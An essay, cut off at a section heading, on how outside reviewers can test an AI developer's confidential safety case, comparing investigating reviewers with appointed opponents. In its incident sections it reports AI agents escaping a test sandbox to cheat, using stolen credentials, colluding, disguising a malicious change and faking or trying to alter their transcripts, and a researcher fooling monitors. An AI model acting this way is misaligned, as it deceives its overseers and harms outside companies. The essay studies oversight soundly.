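# How independent auditors should test an AI developer's confidential safety case

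## What a confidential safety case is and who tests it

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in nuclear power, offshore oil, aviation and defence have written them for decades, often because regulators would not let them operate without one. AI developers began to adopt the idea around 2024. An AI developer's safety case would contain much that the developer does not publish, so an outside reviewer may read all of it in confidence while everyone else sees a shortened version or nothing. The reviewer then has to judge the argument with only the developer to supply the facts, and people who have thought about this problem disagree about how to do it.

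### Where the practice comes from

A 1957 fire in a plutonium-production pile at Windscale led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the nuclear industry's formal adoption of safety cases to 1965. Today an operator needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and the standard licence requires it to produce an adequate safety case (ONR, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*). Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in July 1988. The official inquiry made 106 recommendations, and *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) notes that the first was a safety case for every installation.

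Before safety cases, regulators in safety-critical industries mostly checked whether a product followed set design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because the rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their own systems comprehensively. A safety case instead requires the company to persuade the regulator that its system is safe. This makes sense because the company knows the system best, but it also means that the party with the most to gain from approval writes the argument.

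The standard warning about safety cases comes from the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft in which fuel could reach very hot pipes at the bottom of the fuselage. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry into the crash of one of these aircraft, recalled that a history of fuel leaks had raised no alarm and that the safety case, outsourced in 2004–5, had produced "a large amount of paper". *CoDefeater* (2024) uses the crash to illustrate confirmation bias, a risk when people set out only to prove a claim. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues worry that AI safety cases could drift into it. They complain that AI researchers tend to argue at the end of development that tests found nothing wrong, whereas an aerospace engineer would also have to defend the design decisions made along the way.

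Safety cases have long been in use, but Buhl and colleagues, who favour them, concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work and that such evidence is hard to produce. Most practitioners still think safety cases help.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, for instance that anyone with a free account can use the model. The objectives define "safe enough". In their sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. The arguments and evidence must show that the system meets the objectives, and the reader should assume that it is unsafe until they do. Test results and a list of good practices that the company followed are therefore not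 a safety case without an explanation of why they show that the system is safe.

For the inside of the argument, ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for nuclear inspectors, gives usable definitions:

- A claim is a statement that can turn out true or false, such as that reactor fuel keeps its fission products contained in normal operation and in foreseeable faults.
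- An argument is the reasoning that links a claim to what supports it.
- Evidence is the set of facts at the bottom: calculations, test results, operating experience.

A safety case is structured like a tree, with the claim of safety at the top, smaller claims supporting it, and evidence at the bottom.

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model and claims that the model cannot carry out multi-day research without human help. The developer cites three pieces of evidence. Its engineers gave the model a suite of research tasks, and the model failed the long ones. A team reviewed internal logs of how employees use the model and found no project that it had completed alone. Research staff said in a survey that the model could not do their work unaided. The developer argues that a model with the ability would have shown it in at least one of these places. Buhl and colleagues call this an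 inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it could not do the harm even if it tried.

Real developers have reasons to make claims of this kind. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework from Claude's developer, Anthropic, treats automated AI research as a threshold for stronger precautions because it could make every other threat develop very quickly. Anthropic would count the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress roughly doubled and automation was the probable cause. The invented claim is much more relevant to replacement than to acceleration, because a model that needs a human every few hours might still speed up a laboratory a great deal.

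That last remark is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt some part of a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types by their target. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a single log of the model finishing a four-day project without human intervention. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a time limit on the task suite that is too short for any multi-day task. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the model may really fail the tasks in the suite, but those tasks may resemble actual research too little for the failure to support the claim well.

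Assurance 2.0 is a stricter method for building such arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under this method, a claim with an open defeater counts as unsupported until the team has investigated the defeater, and so does every claim above it, up to the claim of safety itself. The team can address the defeater by refuting it or by openly accepting it as a residual doubt. Refutations need particular scrutiny because a team under pressure to ship can mark a defeater "resolved" without good reason. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore proposes that the team record why it dismissed each defeater and what it assumed, which gives a reviewer some reasoning to check.

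*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, adds the requirement that evidence discriminate between a claim and its negation. The staff survey in the invented case would fail this test if researchers would have given much the same answers about a model that could work alone for three days, because few of them had ever let it try. The survey would then not support the claim, however honestly they replied. The manifesto also anticipates software that would help people build counter-cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

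### Why parts of it stay secret

In the usual sequence that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator acts on it. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. The sequence does not include publication, and a developer has legitimate reasons for withholding material.

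Some of the material in a safety case is confidential because it is commercially valuable. Internal logs would show competitors which research directions a company is pursuing and how it trains its models, and Anthropic redacts its published Risk Reports to protect, among other things, its training methods and the organisations it works with. Other material is confidential for security reasons, since a full account of what the company's monitoring catches would also show an intruder what it misses. Similarly, a careful report on how testers got past a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same. Publishing a test suite can also make it less useful, because the tasks may end up in the next model's training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, calls for protecting the criteria that reviewers use against gaming.

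The common compromise is to show some readers more than others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving the complete report to boards, company executives and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. Developers' own promises can be vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework in which the company "may also provide" unredacted versions to vetted outside testers or government agencies "as necessities dictate". The promise earned 10% of the available credit for involving external auditors, partly because outsiders could not tell whether an unredacted version would include benchmark results, figures on internal AI use or a survey of employees.

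Confidentiality excludes people who would otherwise contest the safety case. A rival expert cannot rerun the task suite with better tools, someone the system later injures cannot point to the sentence that turned out wrong, and a journalist cannot check the log review with a former employee. Their hostility would be useful, and so would the facts they could bring from outside the developer. Without them, a review depends heavily on what the developer chooses to report. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, welcomes Risk Reports on balance but cautions that they still largely rely on self-reporting. Outsiders also have trouble judging redactions, because a blacked-out training method looks the same as a blacked-out bad result.

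### Who digs, and who is missing

Courts have long faced a version of this problem, and legal scholars distinguish two procedures for handling it. In an adversarial procedure, opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and a neutral person decides based on it. In an inquisitorial procedure, the person who decides, or another official, directs the gathering of evidence. *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi, 2002) traces the distinction to the twelfth century. It first concerned whether a private accuser or the court itself could start a case, and only later who looks for the facts.

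Adversarial and inquisitorial systems put different duties on the parties. According to an undated explainer from LSU Law, lawyers in American adversarial courts may not lie, but they need not volunteer facts that hurt their client, because the other side is supposed to uncover them. If both sides prefer to keep a fact hidden, the judge can do little about it. An inquisitorial judge can ask about it, and may have expert knowledge and investigators to help. Lawyers in that system may not withhold material facts.

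In a one-sided review, only the party that wants approval supplies evidence and argument. Lawyers call such a hearing ex parte. A confidential review of a safety case is one-sided by default, and it remains largely one-sided even when the reviewer asks sharp questions, because the answers come from the developer's staff and servers. The reviewer has no opponent to uncover facts the developer has not disclosed and, in most cases, lacks a judge's power to compel disclosure.

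No country uses a purely adversarial or purely inquisitorial procedure. Guerra, Maraki and colleagues observe in *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (2022) that every existing adversarial system has some inquisitorial component. Parisi treats the difference as a matter of degree, based on how much weight is given to evidence that the judge obtains. He cites the observation that continental judges, despite their authority, depend heavily on the parties for evidence. LSU Law points out that the United States has both adversarial courts and largely inquisitorial federal agencies. Fluet and Lanzi (2021) describe hybrid systems in which the parties question a witness and the judge then adds questions, or the judge goes first. Anyone designing a review of safety cases can also combine the two procedures.

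How much an opponent could add depends on what the opponent knows. Information is private if only one party has it, and correlated if a second party has some independent clue about it. Guerra and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 2000 experiment by Block and others, in which the party who deserved to lose, "Mr. Wrong", held a discrediting fact. In one version nobody else knew anything about it, and in the other his opponent, "Mr. Right", had a clue to what it was. Suppose that the invented developer ran its task suite a second time with better tools, got a result less favourable to its claim and left that run out of the safety case. If no outsider has heard of the second run, the information is private. If a former employee has mentioned it to a rival expert, the information is correlated, and the expert knows what to ask for but cannot prove anything.

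### Three questions for a reviewer

The second run also shows why "is the safety case sound?" is too broad a question. ONR expects a safety case to be "accurate, objective and demonstrably complete for its intended purpose", and checking each of these qualities is a separate job for a reviewer.

To determine whether the evidence is accurate, the reviewer checks whether the model really got the reported scores, whether the logs are genuine and whether the survey tally matches the replies. For a reviewer with access, this is mostly a matter of labour, such as rerunning some tasks and sampling the records.

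The reviewer needs to know whether the developer handed over everything relevant, including test runs that went badly and logs from teams that the review skipped. Accurate records can still mislead if someone chose which ones to include. ONR tells its inspectors to judge adequacy on all the information available, whether or not the operator considers it part of the safety case. That is good advice for an inspector with legal powers, but a reviewer who sees only what the developer uploads to a shared folder will find it hard to follow. Secrecy is most harmful here, because outsiders who might have known of a missing record never learn what the folder contained.

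Even if the evidence is accurate and complete, the conclusion may not follow from it. The model's failure on the test suite may not establish that it would fail at real research. Checking this reasoning takes expertise and some persistence more than access, and any competent person who could read the case could attempt it. A reviewer who reports that "the evidence checks out" may have confirmed only that the records are accurate, but a board could easily take the phrase to mean that the whole case is sound.

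Proposals for the review differ partly because their supporters worry about different questions. Some want the reviewer to investigate by ordering new tests, searching records and questioning staff, instead of assessing what the developer submits. Others would give an opponent access to the same material to build the strongest counter-case, which a neutral person would then weigh. Supporters of auditing want an auditor to check the developer against standards that someone else set in advance, so that the developer cannot negotiate them during the review. Some would not rely on confidential review at all, because an argument that the public cannot read gives the public too little reason to believe its conclusion.

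## The case for a reviewer who investigates

In a confidential review, only the reviewer has much reason to look for evidence against the safety case. Supporters of an investigating reviewer conclude that the reviewer should look for it and treat the developer's document as one piece of evidence among others. Courts in Germany, France and other continental European countries have long worked in roughly this way, and their procedures show what the job involves.

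### How a judge leads an inquiry

The best-known defence of the method in English is *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985) by John Langbein, an American legal historian. He argued that German civil courts avoid the worst faults of American litigation because judges, rather than the parties' lawyers, do most of the fact-gathering. The plaintiff's complaint sets out the facts and names the supporting documents and witnesses. The judge opens an official file, reads what both sides submit and decides which disputed facts could change the outcome. At a hearing on those facts, the judge questions each witness first. The lawyers may then add questions, but they usually have few left to ask. The judge dictates a summary of the testimony into the file, and the lawyers can ask for corrections. If an answer raises a new issue, the judge holds another hearing.

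Holding several hearings instead of a single trial can save a lot of effort, as Parisi explains. Parties who face a single trial collect anything that might prove useful, because the court may refuse evidence they did not disclose beforehand. A judge who holds several hearings can tell them which facts are still unclear and which expensive inquiries no longer matter.

German judges also choose the expert witnesses and write their instructions. The parties can comment on the expert's report and ask for a second expert. Langbein contrasted this with American practice, where trial lawyers called their hired experts "saxophones" because the lawyer plays the tune. He also called the old claim that cross-examination is the greatest engine for discovering truth "nothing more than an article of faith" (quoted in Bryant, *Justice and Advantage in Civil Procedure*). Ronald Allen and three co-authors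 criticized Langbein's account in 1988, asking for "more details and fewer generalities".

The duty to seek evidence on both sides is strongest in criminal cases. German prosecutors and French investigating judges must look for facts both for and against the suspect. A German civil judge has a narrower job, because the parties decide which facts to dispute and their lawyers will complain if the judge overlooks something. A safety case has no second party to point out what the reviewer missed, so its reviewer needs a duty closer to the criminal investigator's than to the civil judge's.

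In *The Faces of Justice and State Authority* (1986), the comparative law scholar Mirjan Damaška distinguished proceedings that settle a dispute from proceedings that carry out a public policy. In a dispute, the parties can reasonably control the facts, since the matter ends when they are content. To carry out a policy, the state needs the right answer whether or not the parties care about it, so an official takes charge. A safety review belongs to the second kind, because the developer and the reviewer have no dispute to settle and both could be content with a system that later hurts someone else.

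Damaška also worried that adversarial trials neglect neutral information, and Parisi quotes his image of a world "illuminated by two narrow beams of light". Parisi also describes a statistical version of the comparison by Froeb and Kobayashi (2000). They model the adversarial court as estimating the truth from the difference between the most favourable evidence each side can produce, and an idealised inquisitorial court as taking the average of an unbiased sample. Neither method is better in general. But in a one-sided review, the adversarial estimate lacks one of its two extremes, while the average still works, provided that the investigator draws the sample.

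### What the reviewer would do with a safety case

The invented developer claims that its model cannot do multi-day research alone. An investigating reviewer would start before reading the safety case. The developer would first supply only a plain description of the model, its planned use and the kinds of records the company keeps. From that description, the reviewer would list the ways the system could be unsafe and the test or record that would reveal each one. For example, the model might be able to do long tasks with better tools than the test team gave it. It might have finished long projects in a team whose logs nobody searched, or employees might count an occasional click on "approve" as human help.

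The reviewer would date this list and give a copy to whoever will make the decision before opening the safety case. Any item the developer has not addressed then becomes a request for evidence or a defeater. The order matters because a well-written argument influences what its reader checks. Someone who has just read that the evidence consists of a suite, some logs and a survey will tend to check those three things.

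The reviewer would also choose what to sample. Suppose the model had in fact completed one in every hundred internal projects alone. If the reviewer picks 300 projects at random from a long and complete register, the chance of missing every such project is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A sample chosen by the developer offers no such assurance, however large it is. The reviewer should likewise pick interviewees from the staff directory and talk to them without their manager present. The reviewer could also rerun the tasks in the task suite with a longer time limit instead of accepting the scores.

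One such investigator was a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR judged that current models would find it very hard to beat the monitors. An investigator with a duty to look for evidence both for and against a safety case should produce mixed findings like these fairly often.

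### METR's proposal for investigating misbehaviour

The most detailed plan for such an investigation concerns incidents, not safety cases. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, to cheat on their test. On 28 July, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to the summary on METR's *Updates* page, it covers the questions to answer, the access this might require and how to share the findings.

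The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions. Some concern the behaviour itself:

- which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards running
- how the agents' reasoning changed as the incident went on
- whether they tried to deceive people or colluded with each other
- whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances

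The remaining questions are about what caused the behaviour. METR wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes.

Existing records cannot settle whether an agent would have done something worse, so METR asks for the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wants complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with automated classifiers to see how often similar incidents occurred there. For a deeper inquiry, investigators would remove parts of the training data and observe how the model's behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. Ideally, outsiders would lead the work, or at least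 review it in depth.

Most of this carries over to a safety case. The reviewer would ask whether the safeguards would hold instead of whether the planned fixes would work, and could search the training data to see whether the invented model had ever finished a long research task during training. METR's August report on the Hugging Face incident is a precedent for sharing the results. It opens with a statement, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Readers therefore have an outsider's word that the redactions don't hide a bad result, which a developer's own redacted report can't give them.

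### Fuller's objection

Around 1960, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made the main argument against judges who investigate. Nobody can look for everything, so an investigator needs a provisional theory to decide where to look. Even a perfectly honest investigator then notices facts that fit the theory more readily, treats the others as minor, and comes to accept the theory as the conclusion. Fuller thought that opposing advocates prevent this because each continues to argue for a rival reading of the facts until the judge has heard both. He doubted that one person could do the same alone by arguing each side wholeheartedly in turn. *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag, 2003) reports that John Thibaut and Laurens Walker later claimed experimental support for the view that adversarial procedure counters bias better.

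An AI reviewer may settle too early on guilt. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* observes that when researchers have investigated alarming behaviour by AI models, they have mostly found benign explanations. A reviewer may also settle too early on innocence. METR had little time at OpenAI and used AI models to read many of the transcripts. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed this analysis, which he called "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

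One case shows how this happened. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private software repository, under an innocuous description. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had another AI analyst check, and it suggested that the write-up might have been too harsh, since the other agents had approved the plan. (A footnote in METR's report tells the story, and readers quote it in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong.)

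### A file that the developer assembled

Fuller imagined an investigator who misreads the evidence, whereas a reviewer of an AI developer may never receive it. Continental judges also rely on the parties for evidence, but those parties are opposed, so they have reasons to supply different parts of it.

The August inquiry at OpenAI shows how far this dependence can go. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators could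 not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers, so they lacked the first item on METR's July list. To its credit, OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate, and their report still revealed a great deal about how the agents cooperated.

A developer can leave things out without meaning to. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found that its Claude models had hacked into three companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the company later discovered a set of sessions it had missed, which led it to a fourth incident. An outsider who sampled randomly from the original 141,006 sessions could not have found that fourth incident.

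The model under review might also tamper with the file. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that at least 20% of the agents in the OpenAI dataset showed clear interest in altering their transcripts, mostly to fool an imagined automated grader. METR found faked outputs in at least 96 transcripts. All of these were small tests that were easy to notice, and Greenblatt reports no successful edit to the underlying record. Even so, a reviewer who samples logs now has to check who could write to them.

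### Which replies work

An obvious reply to Fuller is to appoint two investigators, which helps if they work separately and think differently. METR's second AI analyst met neither condition, because it was commenting on the first analyst's work and came from the same family of models as the agents under investigation. Two human reviewers who trained in the same laboratory and share a draft from the first day could fail in the same way. And if the developer controls what goes in the file, even two very different investigators will both miss a record that was left out.

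Defenders of the inquisitorial model can also point out that continental systems often separate the investigator from the person who decides. In serious French criminal cases, an investigating judge builds the file and other judges hold the trial, so the deciders have no theory of their own to protect. For a safety case, the reviewer would report to a regulator or a board that had taken no part in the inquiry. This is a good answer to Fuller, but it adds no facts, because the investigator selects the decider's file from material the developer has already selected.

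Separation also does little if the investigator fears the developer. Parisi cites Glaeser and Shleifer's suggestion that medieval France turned to state-employed judges because they were harder for litigants to bully or bribe. A reviewer who depends on the developer's goodwill for future access lacks that protection, though the terms of the review can help. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to let METR publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

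Reviewers do better when they make an independent first assessment before reading the developer's file. A reviewer who has already written down several rival explanations is less likely to settle on one without noticing. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on finding out whether bad intent lies behind a model's behaviour, also makes generating hypotheses the first step of its protocol. Because the developer controls what goes into the file, it also helps to have a record of what the reviewer expected to find before seeing that selection. If the file leaves out a log review, the reviewer can then spot the omission because a question on the list remains unanswered.

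The OpenAI inquiry nearly followed this order. Greenblatt and his colleagues did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, so it could not have influenced theirs. But checking OpenAI's claims was outside their scope, and a safety review would have to include that second step.

A reviewer who knows what evidence to expect still has to obtain it. For example, the invented developer did not report the second run of its task suite. The reviewer's list would include a request for every run, and with access to the company's computing records, the reviewer could look for runs the developer had not mentioned. A reviewer who sees only a shared folder has to accept the developer's answer. In that case, a former employee who had heard about the second run would be more useful than another investigator.

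## The case for an appointed opponent

A reviewer cannot count on a former employee coming forward to reveal a second test run. But a board or regulator can hire someone whose only job is to argue that the safety case fails, and give that person access to the confidential material. Supporters think that two people with opposed jobs will discover more than one person with a duty to be fair would. Economists have tried to prove something similar, and their proofs are most useful for identifying the conditions under which it holds.

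### Paying people to disagree

The standard argument comes from *Advocates* (1999), in which Dewatripont and Tirole asked why organisations so often listen to partisans when they could ask one impartial person to look into both sides. A simplified version of their model follows.

A board has to decide whether to tighten the limits on an AI model, loosen them or leave them alone. Evidence of danger alone is a reason to tighten the limits, and evidence of safety alone is a reason to loosen them. If the board has both kinds or neither, it leaves the limits alone. Searching for either kind takes effort worth $10,000 and succeeds with probability x. The board cannot see how hard anyone searched, so it can base pay only on its final decision.

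Suppose the board hires one reviewer to search on both sides. It offers a bonus w for a change in either direction, but none for leaving the limits alone, because a reviewer who did nothing would collect it. A reviewer who searches on only one side gets the bonus with probability x. Searching on both sides raises this to 2x(1 − x), the chance that exactly one search succeeds. The second search adds only x(1 − 2x), because a second find can cancel the first and forfeit the bonus. To make the second search worthwhile, w must be at least $10,000 / [x(1 − 2x)]. If x is 0.4, that comes to $125,000, and the board expects to pay $60,000 for $20,000 worth of effort. If x is 0.5 or more, no bonus is large enough.

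Now suppose the board hires two advocates and pays one only if the board tightens the limits and the other only if the board loosens them. Each gets a bonus when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens with probability x(1 − x). A bonus of about $41,700 is then enough to motivate both, and the board expects to pay $20,000 in total, which equals the cost of the effort. Each advocate still misses the bonus when the other finds something, but can't prevent that by searching less hard.

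The lone reviewer also has a reason to hide evidence. If they find evidence on both sides, they earn $125,000 by reporting only one side and nothing by reporting both. Advocates also hide evidence that hurts their own side, but somebody else is looking for it.

This argument assumes that the board bases pay on its decision. If it could pay for evidence directly, a single reviewer would have less reason to stop halfway. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, also considers contracts that reward the information provided, and argues that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents. The simplified model also leaves out people's concern for their reputations and for getting the answer right.

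The arrangement is even cheaper for a safety case, because the developer already argues for approval at its own expense and has an enormous stake in the outcome. The board only has to pay for the opposing side. An impartial investigator would spend part of the budget looking for favourable facts that the developer would supply anyway.

### Learning from silence

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, the economist Hyun Song Shin (1998) compared an arbitrator who listens to two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. He found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even when the investigating arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as the parties. His explanation was that an arbitrator can learn a good deal from a contest in which neither party proves anything, provided the burden of proof falls on the right party.

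A small example, much simpler than Shin's model, shows how. Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and anyone who knows which it is can prove it with a record that nobody can forge. The developer has a 90% chance of knowing, and the opponent has a 30% chance. Each produces a record only if it helps their side.

If the developer and the opponent both stay silent, the decider should be 87.5% confident that the model is unsafe. If the model is safe, both stay silent only when the developer doesn't know, which has a probability of 10%. If it is unsafe, both stay silent whenever the opponent doesn't know, which has a probability of 70%. This reasoning is an adverse inference, which treats a party's failure to produce evidence as a sign that the evidence is unfavourable.

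The decider should rule against the developer whenever nobody proves anything. That rule gives the wrong answer only when the model is safe and the developer doesn't know it, which happens 5% of the time. An investigator with the parties' average chance of knowing whether the model is safe, 60%, would have to guess in the other 40% of cases and would be wrong 20% of the time overall. Shin's 1996 working paper attributes the advantage to increasing returns. Each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the last, which isn't true of the arbitrator's own information.

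This result is weak support for an appointed opponent, because the opponent contributes nothing to it. A decider who heard only the developer, and refused approval whenever the developer failed to prove safety, would also be wrong 5% of the time. The error rate is due entirely to the burden of proof, which a one-sided review can also impose.

The opponent matters more when the developer can show favourable evidence and still withhold other evidence, as the invented developer did with its second run. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models this situation in a way close to Shin's. One party shows a favourable record, the other shows nothing, and the decider must estimate the chance that a second, decisive record exists, which depends on how likely the silent party was to find it. With the figures from the paper's worked example, the decider should put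 the chance of a hidden record at about 23% if the opponent could not have found it, and about 13% if the opponent had an even chance of finding it.

If an appointed opponent finds no problems, that is evidence in the developer's favour, but only in proportion to the opponent's access. A board that hears "our opponent found nothing" and doesn't ask what the opponent could examine would trust the safety case too much.

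Shin also assumed that the parties can withhold records but can't falsify them, and warned that his result might depend on this. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) shows that it does. When both sides know the truth and can misreport it, but lose something by doing so, a decider who hears them will sometimes choose wrongly. An investigator with a good enough chance of obtaining precise information does better. Some parts of a safety case, such as a test score that the opponent can reproduce, fit Shin's assumption quite well. The developer's statement that it ran the test only once doesn't fit, unless the opponent can check it.

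In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet (2011) also let the parties exaggerate, with bigger exaggerations costing more. Each party chooses whether to speak in the adversarial procedure, while the arbiter chooses whom to hear in the inquisitorial one. As long as the parties don't waste too much on exaggeration, the inquisitorial procedure does better when accuracy matters very little or very much, and the adversarial procedure does better in between.

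Because accuracy matters a great deal in a safety review, this result counts against letting the developer and the opponent choose when to speak. It still leaves room for an opponent whom the decider can summon, because the inquisitorial arbiter can order both sides to testify. Ordering both to testify is the best policy when exaggerating takes many resources and testifying takes few, because each side exaggerates less when the other also speaks.

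### Opponents without a quarrel of their own

The best-known appointed opponent was the Catholic Church's Promoter of the Faith, soon nicknamed the devil's advocate, who from 1587 had the job of arguing against people proposed for sainthood. He read the file that a candidate's supporters had assembled, wrote objections to the evidence of virtue and miracles, and waited for their reply. He did not have to believe that the candidate was unworthy. The supporters did not choose him, and he held a permanent office, so he could risk annoying them. In 1983 Pope John Paul II cut the role back and put each case in the charge of an official called the relator, whose role was closer to an investigator's than an opponent's.

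A devil's advocate mostly criticises a file that other people compiled, while a red team, a group paid to attack a system, can produce its own evidence. For the invented developer, the red team would give the model better tools and try to get it to complete a three-day research project without help. One success would directly rebut the developer's claim, but failure would be weaker evidence because a better team might have succeeded.

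An opponent can also put the attack in writing. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, proposes that regulators read a "risk case", an argument that the system is unsafe, alongside the developer's safety case. A counter-case aims for less, but if the developer bears the burden of proof, a good one is enough to block approval. The opponent has to show only that nobody has given adequate reason to think the model can't do three days of research alone, not that it can.

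The opponent can follow the Assurance 2.0 method, going through the whole argument step by step and listing its defeaters. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six did this before writing three counter-cases. To avoid groupthink, each member first read the safety case alone and noted concerns. Two members later took one branch of the argument each, listed its defeaters and criticised each other's lists. To write the counter-cases, the team brainstormed plausible alternatives and developed the most promising into structured arguments with evidence.

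A counter-case can combine defeaters into a single argument, which a list of them can't do. Suppose an opponent complains that the invented developer's task suite used poor tools, that its logs came from employees with the same poor tools, and that its survey asked those employees for their opinion. The developer could answer each complaint separately by pointing to the other two pieces of evidence. In a counter-case, the opponent would argue that all three pieces of evidence depend on the same tools, so if the tools held the model back, all three would be wrong at once.

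Barrett and colleagues also followed the advice of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, that reviewers should set out to show that the system is unsafe. They call this a powerful way to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the safety case. It is also easy to adopt, since it requires no new office or contract. But a reviewer can drop this attitude when the work becomes tedious or the developer's staff are pleasant, and Dewatripont and Tirole's argument was about what people have reason to do when nobody is watching.

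### How hostile questions can make decisions worse

Appointing an opponent can also backfire. Fluet and Lanzi's main result is that cross-examination without safeguards makes decisions less accurate, even when the decider fully understands what the cross-examiner is trying to do.

Suppose that in a safety review the developer bears the burden of proof and has shown a favourable record. The opponent has found no evidence against it, and so questions the developer to suggest that something is missing. Questioning is an imperfect test, which honest developers sometimes fail and deceitful ones sometimes pass. The opponent chooses how harsh to make it. A harsher test catches more deceitful developers but also fails more honest ones, and the decider will ignore a failure on a test that nearly everyone fails.

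The opponent therefore makes the test as harsh as possible while keeping a failure just strong enough to change the decision. At that point, a developer who fails is exactly as likely to be right as wrong. Refusing approval then prevents as many wrong approvals as it causes wrong refusals, so the total number of errors stays the same.

Both sides then search less for evidence, because the opponent can win by asking questions and the developer is less likely to win even with good evidence. A real developer that expected an opponent to seize on every awkward result might well run fewer tests. The decider ends up with less information than if nobody had asked questions.

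The safeguard in an American or English trial is redirect examination, in which a witness's own lawyer asks follow-up questions. The developer's side can then bring out the innocent explanation that the opponent avoided. Knowing this, the opponent has to choose a test that will survive the reply. In Fluet and Lanzi's worked example, the effect is large:

| Procedure | Developer finds the evidence | Opponent finds the evidence | Honest developer fails | Deceitful developer fails | Correct decisions |
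|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 85.6% | 50.3% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Opponent questions | 79.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Opponent questions, developer replies | 84.4% | 41.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

A right of reply cuts the share of honest developers who fail from 44% to about 5%, but decisions are only slightly better than with no questioning. When Fluet and Lanzi change what kind of test is feasible, questioning with a reply does slightly worse than no questioning, at 76.0%. The exact figures come from invented inputs and shouldn't carry much weight, but the reduced searching is a general result of the model.

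The model is less discouraging for a safety review for two reasons. Fluet and Lanzi count a wrong approval and a wrong refusal as equally bad, but a board might accept some extra wrong refusals if approving a dangerous system is much worse than delaying a safe one. They also suggest examination by the court as a substitute for redirect, so the board can avoid the harm without giving up questioning.

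In the model, however, hostile questions followed by a reply reveal the same information that a neutral examiner would get by asking the same questions. If that is roughly right, an opponent's advantage over an investigator has to come from looking harder for evidence.

### A stake, some facts and a neutral decider

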